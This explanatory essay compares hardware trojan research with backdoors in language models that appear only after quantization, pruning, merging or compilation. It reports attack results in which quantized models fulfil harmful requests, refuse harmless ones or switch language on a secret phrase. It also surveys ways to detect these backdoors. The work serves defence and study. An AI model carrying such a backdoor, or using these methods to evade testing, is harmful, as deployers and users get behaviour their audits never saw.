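# What hardware trojan research teaches about model backdoors activated by deployment transformations

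## Chips, neural networks and behaviour that appears only after conversion

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious modification of a computer chip or its design. Researchers have studied hardware trojans for about two decades, largely because most companies that design chips no longer manufacture them, so a finished chip has passed through several firms that its buyer cannot watch. In the 2020s a related worry arose about neural networks. An attacker can publish a model that behaves well when people download and test it, but misbehaves only after a user compresses it, combines it with another model or otherwise converts it. In both cases, what people inspect differs from what runs. Chip engineers have long experience with that difference, but how much of it helps with models depends on how a design becomes a chip and how a released model becomes a running one.

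### Triggers and payloads

*Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) defines a hardware trojan as a malicious, undesired and intentional modification to a circuit. The intent makes trojans hard to test for. Test engineers know fairly well how accidental faults such as broken wires or badly formed transistors behave, so they can write tests for the likely ones. Shakya and colleagues remark that an intention, unlike a defect, cannot be modelled. Whoever hides a trojan also knows the standard tests and will try to get past them.

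A trojan may change what the circuit does, for instance by bypassing encryption or giving an ordinary user administrator privileges. It may also slow the chip down, make it fail early, or leak secrets such as encryption keys, sometimes through indirect channels like the chip's power consumption.

Most trojans that worry researchers have two parts. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes the trigger as the part that sets the trojan off and the payload as the part that then alters the chip's function. The survey *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) gives the example of a time bomb, in which a counter is the trigger and the circuitry that changes the value of one signal is the payload. Until the counter reaches its target,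 the chip behaves like any other of its kind. An attacker therefore wants a trigger condition that almost never occurs in testing but that they can cause at will. Some trojans have no trigger and run from the moment the chip has power.

### From specification to silicon

Chip design begins with a written specification of the chip's functions, requirements and external interfaces. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching programme at five European universities that starts with this step and follows the main phases of industrial practice. Engineers then write the design as register-transfer code, in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. The code describes how values move between the chip's registers, which are small internal stores, and what happens to those values on the way. It looks like a computer program, and people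 can review it in the same way.

Few teams write all of it themselves. *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting design quality from Verilog code, notes that teams save time at this stage by using circuit designs from other companies, known as third-party intellectual property (IP). According to Shakya and colleagues, most of these blocks arrive encrypted or as finished layouts, so the buyer often cannot inspect how they work.

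A synthesis program next turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It takes the gates from a library for the chosen manufacturing technology. Trippel and colleagues liken this step to compiling software. *Report on Secure Hardware Assurance Reference Dataset (SHARD) Program* (Black and Okun, 2024), published by the US standards agency NIST, also compares turning Verilog into a netlist to turning C or Rust into a binary file. In both cases, people mostly read the code, but the machine runs the converted version.

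The netlist does not yet specify the chip's geometry. In physical design, engineers and their tools divide up the chip's area, place every gate, supply power and a clock signal, route the wires, and keep adjusting until signals arrive in time. The result is a layout, a file of geometric shapes for each layer of the chip. When the layout satisfies the design and manufacturing rules, the team signs it off and sends it out for fabrication, packaging and testing. According to *VeriLoC*, taking a design through the full set of design tools takes months, even for large teams.

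Most chip design companies cannot observe how their chips are made, because they send their layouts to an outside factory, or foundry. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate, for 2020, of 15 to 20 billion dollars to build a leading-edge foundry, which is more than most semiconductor companies, and even states, can afford. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), the design company must trust that nobody tampers with the files, masks or wafers in transit, and that the foundry builds exactly what the layout specifies. Errors and sabotage introduced at this stage tend to remain, since Black and Okun call it "nearly impossible" to patch a chip after manufacture unless its designers included spare components.

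Engineers run checks at almost every step. They simulate the code block by block and then as a whole, run the design on a reprogrammable chip with real software and peripherals, check the layout against the rules, and test the silicon when it comes back. Each check examines the design in only one form. A simulation of the register-transfer code is evidence about the silicon only if every later step preserves the code's meaning. Pezzarossa and colleagues observe that, even among honest students, a subsystem that passes simulation may still not produce a working chip.

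Shakya and colleagues name three parties who might insert a trojan: the vendor of third-party IP, the design house (through a rogue employee or a corrupted design tool) and the foundry. For a comparison with neural networks, the most important distinction is whether the attack is in the design or in its conversion. A dishonest source, such as a vendor who sells a poisoned circuit block, supplies a malicious design that everyone downstream faithfully carries into silicon. A dishonest converter receives a sound design and alters it while transforming or manufacturing it. Trippel and colleagues and Dorschel and colleagues both study dishonest converters, assuming an honest design house and an attacker at the foundry or on the way to it. The information-flow survey also briefly mentions chip attacks whose triggers fire during the design flow itself, leaving no trigger signal in the circuit for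 a detection algorithm to find. Something very similar can happen to a neural network.

### What users do to a model before they run it

A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this through many layers. Most of the model's weights are these multipliers. Training sets the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. They correspond to a chip's design, except that nobody wrote them and nobody can review them line by line.

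Developers commonly release weights at 16 or 32 bits each. Many users then alter the weights before running the model, and each alteration is a deployment transformation. The released model is the source model, and the transformed model that runs is the deployed model. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) describes three common kinds of transformation, and fine-tuning is a fourth.

Quantization stores a model's weights as lower-precision numbers to save memory and computation. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) examined four small language models, whose average size fell from 9.74 to 2.81 gibibytes when quantized. Some methods round by a fixed rule. Others first run sample text through the model and pick the low-precision weights that best preserve its internal values or its output, so the choice of sample text can affect the deployed model.

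Pruning removes individual weights, or whole blocks of them, that are thought to be unnecessary. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, so that the result has abilities from each. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, such as a company's own documents, which shifts the weights a little. It is the only one of the four that needs further training, so it is the only one in which the user's own data directly drives the change.

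Four made-up weights show what happens in each case.

| Form of the model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.17 | −0.62 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Quantized to steps of 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Pruned (smallest weight removed) | 0.17 | −0.62 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Merged half and half with a model whose weights are 0.11, −0.50, 0.09, 0.40 | 0.14 | −0.56 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
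| Fine-tuned (one possible outcome) | 0.18 | −0.60 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Converting a model for deployment produces one that does not exactly match the source. If nobody has tampered with the model, the difference usually matters little. The deployed model does roughly what the source model did, perhaps slightly worse, and users have come to regard conversion as routine. Some attackers rely on users treating it that way. A transformation-triggered backdoor is hidden behaviour that is absent from the source model but present in the deployed model.

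### Why rounding can hide a difference

Simple quantization with step size *s* replaces each weight *w* with *s* × round(*w*/*s*). With a step size of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2, including 0.17 and 0.23. The mapping is many-to-one, so no one can recover the original weight from the quantized value alone.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, multiplies it by a danger score for each request, and refuses the request if the product exceeds 1.1. For a request with a danger score of 5, a model with weight 0.23 gets 1.15 and refuses, while a model with weight 0.17 gets 0.85 and complies. Quantization rounds both weights to 0.2, which gives 1.0, so the quantized model complies. Because the two original models behave differently on this request, their shared quantized form can match only one of them. A test of the 0.23 model before quantization would correctly record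 a refusal, but the same model would comply after rounding.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., 2026) states this in general terms. For a model *M* and a quantizer *Q*, it defines a Quantization Behavioral Equivalence Class as the set of all source models *M′* for which *Q*(*M′*) = *Q*(*M*). The name is slightly misleading, since the paper proves that models with the same quantized form need not behave the same way. At least one weight can move within some interval without changing its rounded value. The model's outputs vary continuously with its weights, and in any ordinary network some such movement changes them, so the class contains two models that give different outputs for the same input. Practical quantizers are less regular than the toy example (NF4, a popular 4-bit format, has sixteen unevenly spaced values), but the proof needs only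 one interval of nonzero width.

The result shows only that a difference can exist. It would take experiments to find out how large the difference can get and whether anybody can steer it towards a chosen behaviour. The argument also applies better to some transformations than to others. Pruning loses information much as rounding does, since a removed weight might have had any of a range of values. Plain averaging with a model whose weights are known, at a known ratio, loses none, because one could calculate the original weights from the merged ones. A merged model can still surprise its user because its weights are new and nobody has tested it.

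### The validation-deployment gap

Dardini and colleagues call the practical consequence the validation-deployment gap. It arises when a source model is evaluated at full precision and later quantized, but nobody evaluates the quantized model to the same standard. Testing the source model then does not certify the model that runs. Dardini and colleagues note that not every organisation works this way. An organisation that tests the exact file it will run has no such gap, though its tests may miss things for other reasons.

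Seo and colleagues assume an attacker who manipulates a model's weights and publishes it, for example on a public model-sharing site, but has no control over what happens next. The user who downloads and quantizes the model is honest and uses standard software that works as intended. In chip design, the closest equivalent to this attacker is the vendor of third-party IP. The foundry, a concern in much of the hardware literature, corresponds to the user's own quantization program.

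To detect behaviour that appears only after conversion, Dardini and colleagues recommend comparing how the source and deployed models behave, because an audit of the source alone would miss it. They suggest giving both versions the same inputs and examining where their outputs differ (differential testing), probing the topics where a change of meaning would do most harm, and watching for oddly structured changes in the model's internal activity after quantization. They leave the design and validation of such detectors to future work. They also suggest approximating a test of the deployed model by quantizing a candidate model in several ways and flagging disagreement between the results. They consider this only a partial defence because some hidden behaviour survives a change of quantizer.

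More directly, they advise auditing the quantized model itself, and they report that this would have exposed the hidden behaviour in every experiment they ran. That is true, but they knew what they had planted and measured exactly that, while a user who downloads a model doesn't know which behaviour to test for.

### What happens when nobody defends the model

Experiments have shown that an attacker can steer the difference. Early demonstrations mostly concerned image classifiers, according to Seo and colleagues, and a 2024 study extended the attack to language models. Seo and colleagues' paper is about repairing affected models, but it also reports how three published attacks performed on four small language models with no defence in place. They tested for three behaviours. In content injection, the model includes the attacker's chosen content, here the word "McDonald's", in ordinary answers.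 In over-refusal, it declines harmless requests. In jailbreak, it fulfils harmful requests that the full-precision model refuses. They used 150 test prompts for each behaviour, and a second language model judged the refusals and jailbreaks.

The table gives attack success rates, the percentage of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appeared. Each cell shows the lowest and highest rates among the three attacks. The rates after quantization are averages over one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats.

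| Model | Content injection, full precision | Content injection, quantized | Over-refusal, full precision | Over-refusal, quantized | Jailbreak, full precision | Jailbreak, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 17.8–76.4 | 0.2–3.3 | 14.0–33.6 | 0–14.9 | 82.0–88.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0–0.7 | 16.7–99.3 | 0–1.1 | 10.9–100 | 0–1.8 | 84.2–91.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 16.0–54.9 | 0–0.9 | 12.7–95.1 | 0–5.1 | 85.1–91.1 |
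| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0–0.5 | 33.1–68.4 | 0.7–2.5 | 16.7–39.6 | 0–9.3 | 78.0–89.6 |

The jailbreak columns are the most worrying. For every model and attack, the quantized version fulfilled more than three quarters of the harmful requests, while the version a tester would have examined refused most or all of them. Results for the other two behaviours varied much more. One attack made the quantized Gemma model refuse every harmless request in the test, while another made it refuse only about one in nine.

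Hiding the behaviour at full precision usually worked. In 34 of the 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, the full-precision model showed the behaviour about 5% of the time or less. The two exceptions, at 9.3% and 14.9%, were both jailbreaks by the same attack, and a careful tester might well have questioned a model that complied with one harmful request in seven. Seo and colleagues also left one Gemma setting out of their averages because the full-precision model already complied with two thirds of the harmful requests, so the attack had not hidden the behaviour.

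A general knowledge test would not have helped much in detecting the sabotage. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, the quantized models scored about 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points below their full-precision versions. Users expect some loss from compression, and few would suspect sabotage from a drop of that size.

These models are small, with between 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the figures show what an attacker could do, not how many such models are in circulation. The threat extends well beyond quantization. Zhan and colleagues tested 13 quantization, pruning and merging transformations on four models of up to 8 billion weights, and the attack succeeded on at least 20% of test inputs in 137 of 156 configurations. A preliminary experiment in the same paper indicates that ordinary fine-tuning can also activate the behaviour.

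### With and without a secret input

In all the results in the table, the transformation is the only trigger. Once the user has quantized the model, the behaviour appears on ordinary inputs without further action by the attacker. (For a jailbreak, an "ordinary" input is a harmful request in plain words, of the kind any safety test includes.) Such a backdoor is invisible in the source model, but a tester who runs the quantized model on a reasonable range of prompts has a good chance of seeing that something is wrong, even without knowing what to look for.

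Other transformation-triggered backdoors need a secret input as well. Zhan and colleagues built a version in which the transformed model answers in Chinese if the prompt contains a particular three-word phrase, and in English otherwise. Before transformation, their Llama model with 8 billion weights never switched language, with or without the phrase. After 4-bit quantization in the NF4 format, it switched on 95% of prompts with the phrase and on none without it. Even thorough testing of the deployed model would have missed the backdoor if no test prompt contained the phrase.

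This kind of backdoor activates only after the model has been transformed and then given a particular phrase. Testing the transformed file meets the first condition, but testers must still find the phrase, which is close to the problem chip testers have long had with rare triggers.

The separation is not always complete in practice. When Zhan and colleagues used the DARE method to merge their smaller Qwen model with another, the merged model answered in Chinese on 73% of prompts with the phrase but also on 28% of prompts without it. The attacker does not control the user's transformation, and ordinary prompts can expose a secret-input backdoor that is poorly matched to it.

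## How chip trojans are classified, and which kind is closest

Researchers usually classify chip trojans with a scheme from Trust-Hub, a website that distributes example circuits containing trojans so that different teams can test their detection methods on the same circuits. In the lecture slides *Hardware Trojan*, Tehranipoor (2021) counts more than 300 publications that used these circuits. The scheme fits a quantization-triggered backdoor well in some respects and badly in others, and the mismatches indicate where to look for closer analogues.

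### Trust-Hub's six dimensions

Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy* describes a trojan along six dimensions. One is the insertion phase, the stage of production at which the attacker acts: specification, design, fabrication, testing, or assembly and packaging. In the design phase, an attacker might add gates to a netlist, and in fabrication they might alter the masks that the foundry uses to print the circuit. An attacker in the testing phase manipulates the tests to hide a trojan already in the chip, rather than adding anything to it.

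The abstraction level is the form of the design in which the attacker works. At the system level, the attacker can access only modules and the connections between them. The lower levels are, in descending order, register-transfer code, gates, layout and the physical dimensions of individual components. A separate level, the development environment, covers trojans that enter through design tools and their scripts.

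A hardware trojan may be always on or triggered. A triggered trojan activates in response to an internal condition, such as elapsed time or a certain temperature, or an external one, such as a user's input or a signal from another component. Triggers can be extremely rare. Shakya and colleagues put the activation probability of one Trust-Hub trojan, in a network controller, at about 6.4 × 10⁻²³.

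A trojan may change what the chip does, degrade its performance, leak information or deny service. It may be located in the processor, the memory, the input and output circuits, the power supply or the grid that distributes the clock signal.

The last dimension, physical characteristics, has four parts. Size is the number of transistors or gates the attacker adds or removes, and distribution is how close together they are. Type is either functional, meaning the trojan adds or removes components, or parametric, meaning it only alters existing ones, for instance by thinning a wire. Structure is whether the attacker had to rearrange the original layout to make room. Tehranipoor notes that a rearranged layout changes the chip's delay and power consumption, which makes the trojan easier to detect.

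Shakya and colleagues sorted 88 circuits by insertion phase and found 80 in design, 8 in fabrication and none in the other three phases. By activation, they listed 79 as triggered and 11 as always-on, with some overlap. No circuit represented the development environment, so testing a detection method on the whole collection could not have shown whether it catches trojans that work through design tools.

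### Classifying a quantization-triggered backdoor

The table classifies the simplest case, a backdoor that needs quantization and no secret input.

| Dimension | Quantization-triggered backdoor | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | Design: the attacker changes the weights before releasing the model | Good |
| Abstraction level | The weights, which resemble a netlist in being complete, exact and hard for people to read | Loose |
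| Activation mechanism | A production step activates it, and it is always on afterwards | Poor |
| Effect | Changed function or denial of service, depending on the behaviour | Good |
| Location | No particular component | Poor |
| Physical: type | Parametric, since the attacker alters existing weights and adds none | Fairly good |
| Physical: size and distribution | No separate circuit to measure | Poor |
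| Physical: structure | Unchanged: the model has the same layers and the same number of weights | Good |

The effects of these backdoors fit the existing trojan categories. A model that refuses harmless requests denies service, and one that starts fulfilling harmful requests has changed its function. In a military example, Dardini and colleagues manipulated two English-to-Ukrainian translation models and tested them on synthetic battlefield messages. At full precision the models never confused friend with foe, but after quantization they swapped the two up to 85% of the time.

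Activation is the attribute that fits these backdoors worst. An always-on trojan is already active when a tester switches on the chip, whereas the backdoor stays inactive in the source model however long the model runs. A triggered trojan is activated by an event during operation, but no event during the source model's operation will activate the backdoor. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), a paper on removing such backdoors, describes quantization as an implicit activation condition. Trust-Hub's closest category is probably the physical condition. A tester can heat a chip to see whether its behaviour changes, and can quantize a model for much the same reason. Heating doesn't replace the chip, though, whereas quantization creates a new set of weights.

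Backdoors that also need a secret input, like the three-word phrase in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, need two entries under activation, a production step and then a user's input. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) repeats an earlier attack of this kind on image classifiers. In an ordinary backdoored classifier, used as a control, the attacker's trigger worked on 94.9% of images at full precision. The quantization-activated classifier became vulnerable only at reduced precision, and at 8 bits the trigger worked on more than 90% of images. Both classifiers were about 83% accurate on clean images at full precision, so a tester could not have told them apart by ordinary accuracy.

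The physical dimensions fit model backdoors badly because they describe a trojan as a separate group of extra gates that takes up room on the chip. In a manipulated model, the attacker changes the values of weights the model already uses for other tasks. Some weights may matter more to the backdoor than others, but removing them could also harm the model's intended behavior.

Parametric trojans are closer to model backdoors. In one Trust-Hub circuit, the only change is a widened wire. Most parametric trojans, however, only make a chip slower or less reliable, because a wire's width usually has little effect on what the chip computes. A model's weights determine its function, so an attacker can give it entirely new behaviour by changing only the weights.

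### Trojans that the design flow activates

Some chip trojans become active through a production step, though Trust-Hub's scheme has no category for them. The closest match to a model backdoor activated by a deployment transformation is an attack on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file. Design tools convert the engineer's code into a netlist, assign it to the chip's existing components, plan the connections and write the file.

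Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch described this trojan in *Malicious LUT* (2016). A LUT, or lookup table, is a small configurable component in an FPGA. They observed that an ordinary trigger, however rare, makes the circuit depart from its specification on some inputs, so a tester who could simulate every input would find the trojan. Their trojan remains formally equivalent to the original design code throughout the design flow, so a mathematical proof that the two behave alike would succeed and be correct. The equivalence ends when the last tool writes the configuration file, and from then on the payload is always active.

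This is very close to a quantization-triggered backdoor. In both cases, the malicious behaviour is absent from the earlier form that people test, rather than present and hard to reach, so neither a larger test set nor a better proof about that form would help find it.

In *Proof-Carrying Hardware Versus the Stealthy Malicious LUT Hardware Trojan*, Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner (2019) caught the trojan by checking the configuration file before it was loaded onto a chip. In 2021, the same researchers presented a new attack in *Malicious Routing*. This trojan is activated one step later still, when the device is programmed, and is disconnected in the file that their earlier check examined.

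Corbett's article on *Malicious LUT* for Engineers Australia cites a commentator named Moyer, who thought that only a formal comparison between the final design and the configuration file could catch the trojan. Moyer also thought that only FPGA makers could build the tool, because they did not publish their file formats. *On the Detection and Circumvention of Bitstream-level Trojans in FPGAs* (Ahmed and Platzner, 2022) presents a complete checking procedure for one FPGA family, the iCE40. Model users are in a better position because the common formats for quantized weights are public, so anyone can open the file and run it.

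The move from the file to the programming step matters for model users too, because quantization is not always the last step. Many deployments also use a compiler, a program that translates the model into efficient instructions for particular hardware. Someone who tests a quantized model and then compiles it has not tested the version that runs. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) examines whether an official, unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor. In its experiments, manipulated models behaved normally before compilation, even on inputs that contained the attacker's trigger, but the trigger worked after compilation. The two versions agreed on 100% of clean inputs, so differential testing on ordinary data would not have found the backdoor.

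According to Ahmed and colleagues, compromised design tools insert and activate the FPGA trojan in *Malicious LUT*. The compiler attack, by contrast, used the official model compiler, and the quantizer in Dardini and colleagues' threat model is also uncompromised. Model attackers can therefore do without the compromised tools that the FPGA attacker needed.

### Values that a design leaves open

Another group of chip trojans hides in behaviour that nobody specified. A chip must give the right answer at the end of a long calculation, but the values on its output wires before then may not matter. Engineers can mark such a value as "don't care" by writing an X in the register-transfer code. The synthesis program then fills in 0 or 1, whichever makes the circuit smaller or faster.

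Fern's doctoral dissertation, *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (2016), shows how an attacker could fill in these values instead. In one of her examples, a buffer outputs stored data when another part of the chip requests it. When there is no request, the buffer's output has no specified value, and test engineers have no reason to check it. An attacker could make secret data appear there during those idle moments. Idle moments are common, so this trojan has no rare trigger for a detection tool to search for.

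Equivalence checking, which tries to prove that two forms of a design behave alike, does not detect trojans that use don't-care values. Code that contains these values permits many different circuits, and a netlist passes if it matches any one of them. A netlist that uses the values to carry a secret correctly passes, because it does everything the code requires. Fern confirmed this on a small design with a commercial checker, which found no problem when the clean code was compared with code that contained a trojan, or with a netlist that contained one. Simulating every possible input would not have helped, because the code defines no correct value to check a don't-care value against.

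### Finding the dangerous values

Fern's solution is to check whether a don't-care value can affect anything an attacker can see, rather than whether the netlist matches the code. For a single don't-care bit *d*, let *P* be the set of input sequences for which some visible output depends on *d*. The bit is safe if *P* is empty and dangerous otherwise.

To find out, her program makes two copies of the design, one with *d* set to 0 and the other with *d* set to 1, and gives both to an equivalence checker. If the checker proves that the copies' outputs always match, an attacker cannot use the bit to leak anything. If it finds an input for which the outputs differ, an engineer should replace the X with a fixed value. The program treats all the other don't-care bits as free inputs, so the result covers every way of filling them in.

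Many don't-care bits are harmless. One of Fern's small examples has six. Four belong to a branch of the code that the circuit can never reach, and later logic always blocks the effect of a fifth. Only the sixth can influence an output, so engineers can let the synthesis program choose the other five.

Her main test was a processor for elliptic-curve cryptography, with more than 300,000 gates and 538 don't-care bits. By inspecting the code, she had already found two bits that an attacker could use to help leak the entire secret key. The automatic analysis flagged those two and 33 others as definitely dangerous, cleared 231, and left 272 as possibly dangerous. Some bits remained uncertain because this quick form of the analysis allows any combination of stored values in the circuit, including ones that never occur in operation. Working out exactly which combinations can occur required too much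 computation for a design of this size, though a commercial code-checking tool ruled out 39 of the uncertain bits.

The analysis saves chip area because most of the don't-care bits pose no threat and can be left alone. Fixing only the 35 definitely dangerous bits enlarged the module that contained them by 0.04%, compared with 8% for fixing every don't-care bit in that module.

Engineers do not mark all unspecified behaviour with an X, so Fern extended the method to any signal that should not matter under some condition, such as a data wire while no transfer is taking place. If *x* is the signal, *C* the condition and *f* the function that produces an output, her program looks for a case that satisfies

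*C* and *f*(*x*₀) ≠ *f*(*x*₁),

where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are two different values of the signal. Such a case means that some part of the circuit is using a value that it ought to ignore. Fern tried this on an adder and a communication controller, each in a clean version and a version with a trojan. The method flagged signals involved in the trojans and raised no alarm on the clean versions, and each analysis took less than nine seconds. It does require someone to list the signals and conditions first, which may be impossible to do completely for a complex design.

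Later work showed that checking the code is not enough. Dai and Yavuz, in *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2022), studied circuits that move between a set of states, where a designer may leave some of the moves undefined. They found that engineers must look for these undefined moves, and for trojans that exploit them, after synthesis, because even a synthesis tool that nobody has tampered with may add more undefined moves or change how the states connect. Their method explores which states the circuit can reach, then looks for changes in its output when it arrives from a state that should be unreachable. It needs no clean copy of the design and produced no false alarms on their benchmarks. It does not detect trojans that add a new route into a normally unreachable state, although it can help engineers notice paths that the original design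 did not have.

Their conclusion matches Dardini and colleagues' advice to audit the quantized model itself.

### Rounding is a different kind of freedom

Rounding resembles don't-care values in that a routine conversion treats some differences as unimportant and an attacker exploits them. A design with don't-care values permits many circuits, and the attacker chooses among those circuits. Quantization instead turns many source models into the same quantized model, so the attacker chooses among the sources. That choice affects only how the source model behaves when people test it.

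This gives testers of models an advantage. A don't-care trojan contradicts nothing in the specification, so chip testers have no correct behaviour to compare it with. But if a source model refuses a request and its quantized version complies, anyone who sends that request to both will see the difference. The backdoor goes undetected only if nobody compares the two models or nobody tries an input that reveals it.

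Fern's analysis, however, transfers poorly. It is useful on chips because many don't-care bits never affect an output, so engineers can concentrate on the rest. In a neural network, nearly every weight affects the output for some input, at least slightly. Testing whether moving a weight within its rounding interval could ever change an output would therefore flag nearly every weight, even in models nobody has tampered with. Fern's analysis also considers one bit at a time, while a backdoor is likely to depend on small changes to many weights together, each harmless alone.

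Her remedy does have an equivalent for models. Engineers remove a dangerous don't-care value by fixing it in the code, and a developer could remove the freedom in rounding by fixing every weight at its rounded value before release, so that people test the quantized model itself. A malicious developer could still include a backdoor, but it would be present in the version people test.

Some quantizers offer a closer match to don't-care values because they can round each weight either up or down. With steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.17 would normally become 0.2, but a quantizer may round it to 0.1 if that better preserves the layer's overall output. One source model therefore has many acceptable quantized versions, just as one design has many acceptable circuits. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker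 who controls these rounding choices can plant a backdoor through them alone, without touching the training data or process. The attack preserved the model's accuracy, and they could adapt it to get past existing defences.

Checking that every weight moved to one of its two neighbouring values would not expose this attack, much as equivalence checking does not expose Fern's trojans. The match is imperfect because the quantized model behaves differently from the source model on the attacker's trigger, so a tester who happened to include the trigger would see the difference. The attack also requires control of the quantizer, which the publisher of a source model does not have.

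### Dishonest sources and dishonest converters

Chen and colleagues therefore study a dishonest converter, while Dardini and colleagues study a dishonest source with no control over the conversion. Both attacks produce a quantized model that misbehaves, and a user with only that model might not be able to tell which attack caused it. A user who also had the source model could investigate, but each attack would require different checks.

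Chip researchers make the same distinction under other names. Tehranipoor uses "IC trust" for the risk that a foundry alters a sound layout, and "IP trust" for the risk that a vendor sells a malicious circuit block. *Hardware Trojans* (Xiao, Forte and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field's first decade, considers every combination of dishonest vendor, chip developer and foundry, which gives seven attack models labelled A to G. Four of them have fairly clear counterparts for neural networks.

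| Chip attack model | Dishonest party on the chip side | Counterpart for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A | Vendor of third-party IP | Publisher of the source model |
| B | Foundry | Outside service that converts a sound model |
| C | Chip developer, through a corrupted tool or a rogue employee | Tampered quantization program, or an insider who runs it |
| D | All three | Publisher and converter both, as may happen when a user downloads a ready-quantized model from a stranger |

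A transformation-triggered backdoor belongs in row A with untrusted third-party IP, because the model's supplier plants it and the quantizer works correctly. It can be mistaken for a foundry trojan because quantization, like fabrication, comes late and produces the form that runs. In a foundry attack, though, the party doing the conversion is the attacker.

The row determines whether defenders have a trusted reference, meaning a chip, design or model they believe to be sound and can compare with a suspect one. A design house that distrusts its foundry can compare the finished chip with its own layout, but the buyer of a circuit block has no such reference. Tehranipoor lists the lack of a known trusted version as a basic difficulty of IP trust, and suggests that buyers might use the written specification instead. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni point out in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that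 even this fails if the attacker has tampered with the specification, since every later check depends on it.

Users of a downloaded model are in a similar position to buyers of a circuit block, but worse off in one respect. A circuit block comes with a specification of what it should do, while no document states what a language model should answer to every possible prompt. Users therefore have little to use as a reference besides the source model, which they have reason to doubt.

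If a user repeats the quantization on a second computer, with a separately obtained copy of the software, and gets an identical file, that is good evidence that the converter didn't tamper with the model. The match doesn't help rule out a backdoor planted by the model's source, because a faithful conversion is what activates it.

Attackers' incentives differ too. Polian and colleagues doubt that many foundries would risk inserting a trojan, because foundries are few, cannot quickly move their equipment, and would face enormous legal claims and ruined reputations if exposed. When they wrote, nobody had fully documented a case. They consider it more realistic that an intruder would break into a company's network and replace its design tools with malicious copies. Even so, a malicious tool must automatically find the right place for a trojan in whatever circuit it receives, without mistakes,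 which is much harder than putting a trojan into one known circuit block.

A dishonest model publisher has an easier job than a dishonest chip manufacturer. The publisher can spend as long as they like on a single model and, if anonymous, has no factory or reputation to lose. Their main difficulty is that they may not know how users will convert the model. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who can only target common default settings, from an insider, such as a supplier who knows which quantizer the customer uses. In their experiments, how well a backdoor survived a change of quantizer depended on the quantization scheme and the model's architecture, not only on the number of bits. Switching to an unusual quantizer may therefore protect a user from an outsider's attack, but it isn't guaranteed to.

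The comparison with third-party IP is imperfect because a typical trojan in a purchased circuit block is already there when the block arrives, trigger and payload included. A buyer who simulates the block and happens to hit the trigger will see the trojan work, but no input to a source model will trigger a backdoor that only quantization can activate. The model's publisher has the IP vendor's place in the supply chain, but the backdoor appears as late as the trojan in *Malicious LUT*, and it can appear even if none of the tools along the way is compromised.

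## Testing with inputs

The most direct way to look for a trojan is to give a chip inputs and check its outputs, which engineers call logic testing. They work out the correct outputs beforehand by simulating the design. If they trust the design, they don't need a chip known to be trojan-free for comparison, and ordinary physical differences between chips don't affect the result. A test will detect even a trojan of a few gates if it triggers the trojan and the effect reaches an output. Anyone who can run a neural network can test it in much the same way. For both chips and networks, the difficulty is finding an input that triggers the hidden behavior.

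### Why ordinary tests miss triggers

Factory tests look for accidental defects, usually one at a time. The standard example is a stuck-at fault, in which a single signal stays at 0 or 1 whatever the rest of the circuit does. *Protection against Hardware Trojans with Logic Testing* (Dupuis, Flottes and colleagues, 2018) points out that three of the four possible input combinations are enough to test a two-input AND gate for all such faults. If the fourth combination is rare in that part of the circuit, a full set of factory tests may never produce it, so a trojan triggered by it may not activate during testing.

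A trigger usually needs several signals to take particular values at once, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Dupuis and colleagues count more than four million ways to choose two, three or four signals from 100. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, in *MERO*, estimate that a small circuit of 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals. Including the places where the payload could act, they estimate about 100 billion possible trojans.

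Suppose a trojan activates only on one exact 32-bit value. A random test produces that value with probability 1/2³², so a tester needs about 4.3 billion tests on average. At a million tests a second, that takes about 72 minutes. A laboratory could do this for a single chip. An attacker who doubles the length of the value to 64 bits raises the average to 2⁶⁴ tests, more than four billion times as many, which would take about 585,000 years at the same speed.

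### Driving rare signals

Chakraborty and colleagues designed the MERO test-generation method to improve on blind guessing. They assumed that an attacker will build a trigger from signals that seldom take a certain value. MERO first simulates the circuit on 100,000 random inputs and lists every signal that takes one of its two values at most 20% of the time. It then ranks a pool of random test inputs by how many of these rare values each one produces. Starting with the highest-ranked input, it flips the bits of each input one at a time and keeps a change if more rare values appear. It stops once every listed signal has taken its rare value at least *N* times, usually 1,000.

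The hope is that signals that often take their rare values separately will sometimes do so together. For a trigger of *q* independent signals, the paper estimates the number of times it will fire during testing as

*S* = *c* · *N* · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · … · *p*_q,

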